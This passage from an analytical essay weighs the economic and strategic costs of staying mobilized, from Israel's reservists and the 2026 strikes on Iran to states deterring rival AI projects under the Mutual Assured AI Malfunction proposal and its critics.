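Jewish men who are not Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) make up 36 percent of Israel's workers but 83 percent of those absent on reserve duty. Most Haredi men do not serve. The Bank calculated that using 20,000 more Haredi conscripts in place of reservists would save at least NIS 9 billion a year, because few of the conscripts would be leaving jobs.

About 110,000 of the reservists who served in the first year were parents. In a government survey that Oberman and colleagues cite, 30 percent of reservists' wives with salaried jobs had lost pay, and 73 percent of those who owned businesses said the business had suffered. More convincingly, the share of reservists' spouses without work rose by 40 percent between September 2023 and spring 2025, but did not change among similar women whose husbands had not served.

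The long-term damage to reservists' wages is harder to estimate. Oberman and colleagues expect the average reservist to lose at least 4.7 percent, based on the most cautious of several studies of long absences from work. The average of those studies implies a loss of around 20 percent. The lower figure seems more plausible, since Israeli employers have to keep reservists' jobs open and many people in such studies had no job to return to. But that rule also leaves employers short of workers they cannot permanently replace. In the business sector, 4.5 percent of jobs were vacant in 2025.

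Reservists also became less willing to serve. On 7 October 2023, more reported for duty than the army had called up. About a year later average turnout was 75 to 85 percent, according to Ynet's *Drop in reservists willing to serve raises concern*, and by the summer of 2025 it had fallen below 60 percent. In a 2025 survey of reserve commanders, 85 percent reported a decline, which they blamed on burnout and family strain more than on money or disillusionment with the war (The Media Line's *Home Front Battle*).

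An officer trying to fill an armored brigade in 2025 told a newspaper that reservists expected mostly guard duty and said, "at least let me fight", Israel National News reported. He was describing one brigade, but if reservists elsewhere felt the same way, an army may find it harder to keep them on a quiet line than in a battle. That would be a strain of staying ready that no estimate of lost output includes.

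### Whether the cost hastened the offensive in Lebanon

On the night of 16 September 2024, Israel's security cabinet added the return of the northern residents to its official war aims. Defense Minister Yoav Gallant had just told an American envoy that military action was the "only way left" to bring them home. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the same envoy that they could not return without a fundamental change in the north, according to ABC News' *Israel says halting Hezbollah attacks is now a war goal*. Over the next two weeks, Israel blew up Hezbollah's pagers, bombed Lebanon heavily and sent in ground troops.

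The daily burden that helped bring about the escalation was the displacement of the residents, not the expense of the reservists. Hezbollah's fire would have kept those families from their homes however few soldiers Israel kept on the border, so their displacement was part of the cost of delay rather than the daily cost of readiness.

The economic cost of the displacement had also become small. In November 2023 the Bank estimated that displaced northerners were losing NIS 275 million worth of work a week, pessimistically assuming that nearly all who could not work from home had stopped working. For 2024 it counted only about 6,000 missing workers from evacuated towns in the north and south together. Many of the others had evidently found a way to work. But a second school year had begun with an elementary school in the border town of Kiryat Shmona empty, and ministers had no date to give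 the parents.

The timing counts against reserve duty as a cause. The number of absent workers had fallen for three quarters in a row and was at its lowest since the war began when Israel attacked. If the expense had been pushing the government to attack, the pressure should have been greatest in late 2023, when more than four times as many people were away. But fatigue grew even as the numbers fell, so a minister could have wanted to act before turnout got worse. Gallant and Netanyahu did not argue this in their statements that week, which were about the residents and Hezbollah.

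There is better evidence that the demands on the army delayed the offensive. Israel Hayom (2024) reported that Netanyahu had put the north second to Gaza largely because of the forces and ammunition an offensive there would need. The strain became more open in the summer of 2025, when Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, reportedly ordered a 30 percent cut in reservists in combat zones. A source told The Times of Israel that the reason was manpower rather than a reduced threat. Yet in May the government had approved drafting up to 450,000 reservists to expand the fighting in Gaza, according to Globes' *Treasury empties reserves to finance Iran operation* (2025). Exhaustion seems to have limited what the army could do more than what ministers were willing to order.

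The offensive did not quickly pay for itself through lower reserve costs either. It came with 26,000 more absent workers for a quarter, which cost about NIS 3 billion. In early 2025, about 12,000 fewer workers were absent than in summer 2024, which saved less than NIS 0.5 billion a month. At that rate, Israel would have needed more than six months to recover the cost of the extra reserve duty alone, not counting the deaths, munitions and damage. Part of the saving also came from a ceasefire in Gaza.

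The offensive did better at its stated aim of returning displaced northerners to their homes, as 87 percent had returned by September 2025. Hezbollah had said it would stop firing if Israel agreed to a ceasefire in Gaza, so the northern standoff could have ended peacefully, but the government refused that condition.

### Eight weeks before the strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel fought Iran for twelve days, and the United States joined by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Late that year large protests broke out in Iran. On 2 January 2026 President Donald Trump warned that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, 57 days after Trump's warning.

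At the beginning of January the United States was not ready for a war. It could have carried out a punitive strike, but it had no aircraft carrier in the region and could not fully protect its allies from retaliation, according to *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The carrier Abraham Lincoln received its orders in mid-January and took more than a week to arrive, which gave the Iranian government time to crush the protests. Trump then demanded that Iran give up its nuclear ambitions. A second carrier, the Gerald R. Ford, got its orders on 12 February, and American F-22 fighters reached an Israeli base on 24 February.

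Delay favored Egypt in 1967, but in 2026 it was the attackers who were bringing up forces. Israel was also working around the clock to replace the interceptor missiles it had fired in June, according to Ynet's *Israel on edge over Iran*. Iran could use the time to prepare too, but until late February the United States had a military reason to wait. After that the reason was weaker, and the assembled force made an attack more practical, as Slantchev's model of mobilization would predict.

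Regular American crews did most of the waiting. The fleet of two carriers and sixteen surface warships was the largest in the region since 2003. Of the Navy's 49 ships at sea on operations, 20 were in or near the Middle East. Those ships were unavailable for use elsewhere, and some stayed at sea longer than planned. This is probably the most serious burden of the build-up, and estimates of extra spending do not include it.

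The extra spending was small. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* puts the expense of sending the forces out and bringing them home at $170 million, against about $40 billion for the whole war. The $170 million excludes crews' pay and most of the running cost of ships and aircraft, because the defense budget already covered them. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* (2026) gives a much higher figure by adding American reservists. It takes the $2 billion that the United States spent on activating 17,193 reservists before the June 2025 war and assumes that twice as many served this time. That comes to a little over $4 billion, which is still only about a tenth of CSIS's total for the war. The doubling is a guess, but CSIS's $170 million could well be too low if the call-up was large.

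Israel did not need a mass call-up to prepare for the 2026 strikes on Iran. An air war against Iran takes pilots, ground crews and missile-defense crews rather than tank brigades. Some of the pilots are reservists, but their absence from work does not stop factories. According to Globes' *Young reservists in no rush to find civilian jobs*, the government had already planned to keep 40,000 reservists in service at any given time in 2026, and it significantly increased the number only during the war.

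At the Bank's rate, that planned level costs about NIS 18 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of national output. Relative to the economy, this is slightly more than the cost of the whole waiting period in 1967. But Israel had committed to this level for its other borders and would have paid for it even without a crisis over Iran.

### A calm public

The wait hardly disturbed civilian life. On 26 February the streets of central Jerusalem were busy and tourists were haggling over spices, according to Carey's *Israelis prepare for war against Iran* (2026). The central bank had cut interest rates in January, partly because of "continued security calm" (Bank of Israel's *The Economy and Economic Policy in 2025*), though this was before the Ford received its orders. The disruption began with the attack on 28 February. At about eight that morning, people across Israel received phone alerts telling them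 to go to shelters, and the defense minister declared a state of emergency, according to DW's *What will war on Iran mean for Israel?* (2026).

People prepared privately, and reporters who judged the public mood by cafés would have missed most of the preparation and strain. Michal Weits, whose Tel Aviv home had been hit by an Iranian missile in June, kept suitcases by the door for more than a month. One night, after hearing a rumor that the attack was coming, she and her family got the children out of bed and drove north (Lachter 2026, *Israelis keep suitcases packed and ready*). An article in The Jerusalem Post described the wait as exhausting because it had no end point, and mentioned disrupted sleep.

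Ynet's opinion article *With Iran in the crosshairs, Israel waits in calm* (2026) contrasted this calm with the panic of 1967 and attributed the calm to extraordinary resilience. Experience probably helped too. Keinon (2026), in *Israel Calm as Trump Amasses Forces for War with Iran*, pointed to the memory of the June 2025 war, and a lawyer in Haifa said the threat of war had become "a kind of routine" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

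But in 1967 many Israelis feared destruction, while in 2026 they expected missile attacks like those they had lived through eight months before. In 2026 the army had also left most fathers at home and the buses on their routes. It is easier to stay calm under those conditions, so the comparison is weaker evidence about national character than the article suggests.

### The cost of fighting

Once the war began, it did cost Israeli civilians heavily. The finance ministry estimated the economic loss at NIS 9.4 billion a week under "red" restrictions, which closed schools and limited travel to work, and NIS 4.3 billion under the milder "orange" ones, Zawya reported. The higher figure includes the cost of mobilizing reservists and is a little over a fifth of a normal week's output, close to the share Israel was losing just before the 1967 war. The ministry asked the army to ease the restrictions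 within days.

The ministry's estimate may have been too high. The Bank of Israel's *Growth and Aggregate Activity* estimates that the twelve days of fighting in June 2025, when the army also closed schools and told people to stay near shelters, cost about 0.3 percent of a year's output once the later recovery is counted. That is NIS 6 billion, while twelve days at the ministry's higher rate would cost NIS 16 billion.

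The first 100 hours of the strikes on Iran cost the United States $891 million a day, mostly for missiles, according to CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*. About $47 million of that daily cost went to running the ships, aircraft and ground units, and only about $4 million of the $47 million was not already budgeted. Keeping the full force in place without striking would have cost about as much as running it during the strikes, or slightly less.

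Under the decision rule, if a war cost $40 billion and waiting cost $47 million a day, waiting was worthwhile as long as the chance of a peaceful end was above 0.12 percent a day, or about 3.5 percent a month. Leaders may have expected a much smaller war. On 24 February, CSIS thought the force was too small for a campaign of several weeks, but the fighting lasted 39 days. If leaders expected to spend only $2 billion, roughly the cost of the limited strikes of June 2025, the threshold rises to 2.4 percent a day. If only the unbudgeted $4 million a day is also counted as the cost of waiting, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent a day.

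The United States therefore had little financial reason to hurry. Trump could have waited longer at low cost, but he chose to attack. American officials had gone into talks on 26 February demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and they came away disappointed, according to This Is Beirut's *Inside the Historic 2026 U.S. Military Buildup Leading to the Iran Strikes* (2026).

In 1967 nearly every Israeli household could see the burden of waiting. In 2026 the burden fell on ship schedules and a defense budget that Congress had already passed, where few voters in Israel or the United States would notice it. Neither government therefore faced a public demand to end the wait by attacking, or the kind of pressure to withdraw that helped send India's army home in 2002.

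## Staying ready to act against a rival AI project

The American fleet that waited near Iran in early 2026 cost little extra because its crews were already on active duty. A state staying ready to act against a rival AI project might need even fewer people. If so, it would avoid Israel's main economic problem in 1967, because it wouldn't have to take workers from their civilian jobs. But a rival AI project might also gain strength faster than an army fortifying its positions in a desert. Even in 1967, the enemy's growing strength was a better reason to hurry than the cost of the call-up.

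### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known version of such a standoff, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

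Their argument starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop new weapons far faster than anyone else, and perhaps find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control of its AI, the rivals would be in danger too. Either way, they would have reason to stop the project early, and they probably could, because the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large data centers. Under MAIM, each state expects the others to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so none makes one.

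Hendrycks and his coauthors particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own. Each generation of AI would help build the next, so a lead of a few months could become too large to overcome.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, while a state under MAIM threatens preventive action, before its rival succeeds. The proposal is for states to limit escalation by discussing which projects they would not tolerate, starting with mild measures and opening their projects to inspection.

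It also calls for them to stay ready for a long time. Rivals have to know that a state is ready to act, or they won't be deterred. The standoff might last for years, though not necessarily decades, until states could agree on something more stable. That is far longer than Israel's three weeks of mobilization or India's ten months.

### The critics and the replies

The first detailed criticism came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM would be stable. Michael Mazarr restated their case the following year in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's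 progress to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The RAND researchers also argued that the threat might not stop a determined rival, because a state that carries on and suffers sabotage loses about as much as it would by giving up its project.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on. A missile launch is easy to see and unmistakable, but AI development has no equivalent moment, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Its rival's threat of sabotage might not be believable either, because sabotage could bring retaliation. They point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

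Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that a threat can work without a precise line. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly what would trigger an American response. This is a fair point about vague threats, but the comparison is a little too favorable to MAIM, because a grid failure happens on a particular date and the automation of research may not. The AI company Anthropic estimated that its models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. A foreign agency that had drawn its line at fully autonomous research would have had to decide how to interpret that rise.

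In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, points out that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. In the simulated crises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never halted either. He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where a rival could see whether anyone had crossed it.

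Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to superintelligence deterrence is that a rival's progress is hard to observe (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). A state that counted only chips and data centers could miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. A state could also misread a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud services as a bid for dominance.

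Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but attribute them to the AI race in general. They argue that states would fear and misjudge one another's progress with or without MAIM, so it is better to have agreed steps and open communication. The fear would probably exist anyway, but a public threat of sabotage gives each side a new reason to hide its work, which makes misjudgment more likely.

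In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but Delaney was an early critic, and he evidently does not regard MAIM as far-fetched.

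By 2026 several critics had offered alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience and want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explore how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

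Reassuring a rival faces two obstacles. A country may not keep a promise made now once it is overwhelmingly powerful, and its leaders or their aims may have changed by then. This is Powell's commitment problem applied to AI. But Patell and Guest also note that a frightened rival may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or may expect to catch up. In either case, a modest increase in trust could be enough to keep it from attacking.

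### Who pays for readiness

A state can stay ready in several ways, and each burdens different people. The cheapest is to watch the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to do this, because spying on rivals' technology is already their job. They do not estimate the cost, and the American government publishes only totals for its intelligence spending, about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024. One percent of that, if spent on watching foreign AI projects, would be about $3 million a day. Most of this would not be new spending, but it would take analysts away from other subjects, such as submarines. Mazarr thinks AI will eventually matter more to intelligence agencies than reporting on foreign armies, so the share could grow.

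Permanent organizations also keep cyber and military plans ready. The Pentagon asked for about $14.5 billion for its cyber activities in fiscal year 2025, including the defense of its own networks. No published budget shows how much goes to plans against AI projects, but if it were a tenth, which is only a guess, it would come to about $4 million a day. The spending is ongoing because the plans have to keep up with the rival's defenses.

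Forces on visible alert are more expensive. The best recent guide is the American force near Iran, at about $47 million a day. Taxpayers pay most of this, and crews serve longer deployments. A force facing China or the United States would probably have to be larger. Visible preparations can convince a rival that a state is serious, but the rival might also see them as the start of an attack.

In the last kind of readiness, a state or company slows its own AI work while it waits for talks, perhaps to show good faith or to avoid frightening its rival. The slowdown first hurts the company's investors, employees and customers, and then a government that fears losing its lead.

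The four largest American technology companies invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centers for AI. If a pause idled $100 billion of equipment that would otherwise last five years, the waste would be about $55 million a day. A company that stopped training new models could reduce that waste by using much of the equipment to serve customers with its existing ones. But a long pause could cost it far more in sales if customers were waiting for a better product. The loss depends on which work stops and for how long, so a single published figure would not mean much.

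| Kind of readiness | Who pays | Rough cost per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the rival | Taxpayers | $3 million | 1 percent of American intelligence spending (assumed) |
| Standing cyber and military plans | Taxpayers | $4 million | A tenth of the Pentagon's cyber request (assumed) |
| Forces on visible alert | Taxpayers and crews | $47 million | The force near Iran in 2026 |
| Slowing one's own AI work | Companies, investors and customers | $55 million | $100 billion of idle equipment (assumed) |

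The four together cost a little under $110 million a day, or about 0.13 percent of the roughly $80 billion the American economy produces daily. Israel's share of output just before the 1967 war, 15 to 21 percent, would be $12 billion to $17 billion a day for the United States. Even if the true total is ten times the table's, readiness against an AI project would still be a light burden by comparison.

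The calculation leaves out the strain on people. Intelligence analysts and AI researchers could work under intense pressure for months, and tired analysts make mistakes. But there are few of them, and their families would not hold mass protests to demand a decision.

### The case that waiting is cheap

Under the decision rule, waiting is better when *p*(*W* − *S*) > *c* + *d*. For an AI standoff, *W* is the loss a state would suffer by acting today, including from any retaliation. *S* is the loss from a settlement, such as slower AI progress for both sides. The daily cost of readiness, *c*, is probably small for a government with permanent agencies, so it has little financial reason to hurry. It can also keep watching for years, which gives talks more time and gives the rival less hope of outlasting it. Israel in 1967 had neither a low daily cost nor the ability to wait for years.

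Delay also does little harm if AI progress is gradual, because waiting one more day would not let a rival get too far ahead to stop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many steps, at different speeds in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products.

A rival's success might also be less dangerous than MAIM assumes. Fearon discusses this in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would not end nuclear deterrence. A defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off networks and have several ways of delivering its weapons. An attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy all of those weapons at once.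 If Fearon is right, a state that fell behind in AI would lose influence and wealth but could still prevent an invasion.

Work published by RAND finds that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if it was somewhat better at managing risks and recovering from accidents. China may already be thinking this way. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans go first and focus on using the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

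A state that can stay ready cheaply may still attack rather than wait. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, and a state has little reason to hold back from a cheap attack even when it will probably fail. In the rule, this means a low *W*. If leaders believe they can sabotage a project without being traced, they may expect to lose less by acting than by accepting a settlement. *W* − *S* is then negative, and they have no reason to wait, however likely peace is.

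An AI standoff could look more like the exercises Abecassis describes, with both sides interfering with each other for months, than like Israel's on 4 June, which involved a single decision between attacking and waiting. Each side would seem to lose little by launching a small attack, and could easily underestimate the risk that one of these attacks would start a war.

### The case that waiting is expensive

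The opposing argument depends mostly on *d*, the harm from a day's delay. By one common measure of AI's growth, *d* does not look very large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a three-month wait would let a rival buy about 25% more computing power per quarter. Judged by chips alone, a rival AI project gains strength much more slowly than Amit thought the Egyptian army did in 1967.

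An intelligence recursion could change this. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion reaching superintelligence within months to years of starting. Abecassis thinks it could go too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI engineers' heavy reliance on coding agents may already be an early sign of the process. They also quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a three-month wait would allow as much progress as two and a half ordinary years.

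A state has time to spend several weeks checking its intelligence if recursive self-improvement takes two years, but those checks could use up all the time it has if the process takes two weeks. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI gave advice that depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

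*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why waiting might be safe in a nuclear standoff but not in an AI race. A nuclear first strike makes sense only if its prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the cost of the attempt, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 102. If the chance is one in ten, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Protecting nuclear weapons well makes waiting safe because it lowers the chance that a first strike would succeed.

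In the model's AI race, the state that comes second gets almost nothing, and if the leader loses control of its AI, both states suffer the full disaster. The loser has no second strike, so waiting offers little protection. "Moving first" in the model means racing ahead with one's own AI rather than sabotaging a rival's, but the same fear could motivate either. The result depends on the assumption that AGI brings absolute dominance, which Fearon disputes. Without that assumption, the two standoffs look much more alike.

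Waiting is also worse for a state if its options disappear in the meantime. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if the leading AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government that foresaw this might act while it still had a milder option. Rabin made a similar case in 1967 for striking early.

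Better defenses would also slow the rival down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project properly would take so much time and effort that the project would become much less competitive. Mueller adds that a state has to pay for most defenses in advance, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. So while the rival builds its defenses, the danger from its AI grows more slowly, but the other state is losing the chance to stop it without missiles. If that state knew exactly when the chance would end, it could wait until the day before. But it would probably have to guess, and a cautious government may then act too early.

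A state that slows its own AI work while its rival keeps going might also lose part of its lead each day, even if the delay costs little money. The cost of idle equipment belongs in *c* and the lost lead belongs in *d*. A company would notice the equipment cost in its accounts, but a defense ministry would probably worry more about the lost lead.

Even a long, slow approach to AGI might be dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from an extended period of uncertainty, when states do not know how far their rivals have got, and that faster and more open progress could make the world safer. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Brundage's worry seems more serious if recursion is possible, since a loss of control over AI would be harder to correct than a mistake about a rival's progress. But Kreps is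 right that each additional day of suspicion gives states another chance to misread a rival, and that risk also belongs in *d*.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a state expects that acting against a rival's AI project today would cost it $500 billion, including retaliation and the risk of a wider conflict. A settlement that slowed both sides would cost it $100 billion in delayed benefits, so settling would save it $400 billion. The state puts the chance of a settlement at 0.3 percent a day, or about 24 percent over three months. One more day of waiting is then worth 0.3 percent of $400 billion, or $1.2 billion.

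The state's readiness costs $0.1 billion a day, close to the total of the earlier estimates. Suppose the rival is also moving fast enough to have a one in 1,000 chance each day of gaining a decisive lead, which would cost the state $5 trillion more than acting today. This risk adds $5 billion a day to the cost of delay.

| Assumption | *c*, $ billion a day | *d*, $ billion a day | *c* + *d* | Better choice |
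|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay does no harm | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Wait |
| Readiness costs ten times as much | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Wait |
| The rival might gain a decisive lead | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Act |
| The same danger, but readiness is free | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Act |

The state acts because it fears it will be too late if it waits, so it would make the same decision whether staying ready were free or ten times as expensive.

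That fear rests on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that the state has understood its intelligence correctly. If there is only one chance in ten that the rival has started a recursion, *d* falls to $0.5 billion and waiting is better again. The second is that watching for another day has no value, because the rule leaves out what the state might learn. Arnold describes this choice between waiting for clearer information and attacking now, and warns that fear of being attacked could push both sides toward acting first.

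The other assumption is that sabotage would work. Abecassis expects it mostly to delay the rival. Suppose the delay were six months, and the state had a one in five chance of using that time to reach a settlement or catch up. Acting today would then prevent at most a fifth of the expected loss, so *d* would be no more than about $1 billion and the state should wait. Acting would also leave most of the danger in place, so the state would have to keep paying for readiness afterward, as Israel did after its victory in 1967.

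A government could therefore believe that its rival was extremely dangerous and still have no good reason to attack. For *d* to favor action, the danger must be close, and acting now must remove much more of it than acting later would. Supporters of a strike would probably find it easier to show that the stakes were high than to show that either condition held.

### What could ease the pressure

Israel's rotation of reservists since 2023 has spread the burden but has not stopped turnout from falling. Rotation should work better for the intelligence officers and ships' crews in an AI standoff, because they are professionals with no civilian jobs to lose. It would reduce mistakes from fatigue and let ships go home for repairs. Rotation would not slow the rival, so it helps only when the problem is the daily strain of staying ready.

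A partial stand-down, like Israel's release of some reservists in late May 1967, can do more. In an AI standoff, a government could take its forces off visible alert while still watching the rival. By the earlier estimates, this would save about $47 million a day, a trivial sum compared with the dangers. The larger benefit is that the rival would have less reason to expect an attack, and so less reason to strike first. Ben-Gurion kept his call-up small in 1960 for much the same reason.

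MAIM makes it harder to reassure a rival, because it relies on the rival knowing that a state is ready to act. A government could try sending ships home while still saying publicly that it could respond if necessary. The rival might not feel safer, since it could watch the ships leave without knowing whether the government had also given up its plans for sabotage.

Sharing the costs would matter most in a pause. A government could compensate AI companies for pausing, much as Israel pays its reservists, which would shift most of the loss to taxpayers. The country would lose as much as before, but the companies would have less reason to lobby for an early end to the pause. Compensation might work too well if companies came to prefer being paid to wait over taking part in a settlement. Allies could also share the work of monitoring a rival, which would cost each of them less and let them check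 one another's conclusions.

None of these measures would help much against a rival that might gain a decisive lead tomorrow. A matched pause could help, because it would slow both sides. In the example, suppose the pause cost the state another $0.5 billion a day in lost business but made a sudden breakthrough by the rival one tenth as likely. The cost of readiness would rise to $0.6 billion and *d* would fall to $0.5 billion. Their total of $1.1 billion is less than the $1.2 billion that a day of waiting is worth, so the state should wait, even though readiness now costs more.

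Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, to a series of models of the AI race and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

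Even if both governments saw the advantage of pausing together, each might be tempted to continue in secret. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes publicly agreeing that anyone who breaks a deal should lose more than they gained. This might discourage small violations, but it is hard to see who would punish a state that had already won overwhelming power, so an agreement would need a way to catch violations before they succeeded.

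Verification is therefore the hardest part. Hendrycks and Khoja see promise in early work on ways to check where advanced chips are and to inspect data centers with the help of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful in their chapter of the RAND collection, because civilian and military AI often look identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. Abecassis's earlier red lines would help, since a chip factory is easier to watch than a research program. But they would require states to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, which raises *S* and makes a settlement less attractive.

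Israel stood down in the Rotem crisis of 1960 without inspections because it could see Egypt's alert easing. It could also have checked the parallel pullback that Eban suggested in 1967 by photographing the tanks. A government trying to confirm that a rival had paused its AI research could photograph the rival's data centers, but the pictures would not show what the computers inside were doing.
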